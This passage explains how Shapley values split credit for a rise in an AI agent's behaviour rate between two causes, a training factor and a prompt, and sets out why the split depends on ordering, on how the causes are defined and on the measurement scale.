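Together, A and B raise the rate by 58 points. The Shapley method, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the gains from cooperation, divides this total by adding the causes in every possible order and averaging the results. If A comes first, it adds 8 points and B then adds 50. If B comes first, it adds 10 points and A then adds 48. The credits are

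A: (8 + 48) / 2 = 28 points

B: (10 + 50) / 2 = 30 points.

These credits add up to 58, but the calculation gave each cause half of the 40-point interaction, and no measurement supports that split. The 40 points appear only when both causes are present, just as an answer can depend on both a filtered model and a prompt that supplies the knowledge the model lacks. Giving both orders equal weight is a reasonable rule for dividing credit, but other rules are possible. For example, a rule that follows the order of events would add training first and credit A with 8 points and B with 50.

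The credits also depend on how researchers define the causes. Suppose B consists of two sentences, and neither has any effect without the other. If researchers count the sentences as separate causes, A's Shapley credit falls from 28 points to about 21 and each sentence gets about 18, although the agent's behaviour is the same.

Even the size of the interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. A multiplies the original rate by 5, and B multiplies it by 6. Together they multiply it by 30, as expected if each cause multiplied the rate independently, so there is no interaction on a multiplicative scale.

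The four measured rates do not depend on any of these choices, and they are more useful to a developer deciding what to fix. When both causes are present, removing A would lower the rate from 60% to 12%, a drop of 48 points, and removing B would lower it to 10%, a drop of 50. These drops add up to 98 points, more than the 58 to be explained, because removing either cause also removes the interaction. If the developer controls the training but customers write their own prompts, removing A is probably the better choice, even though B has slightly more credit.
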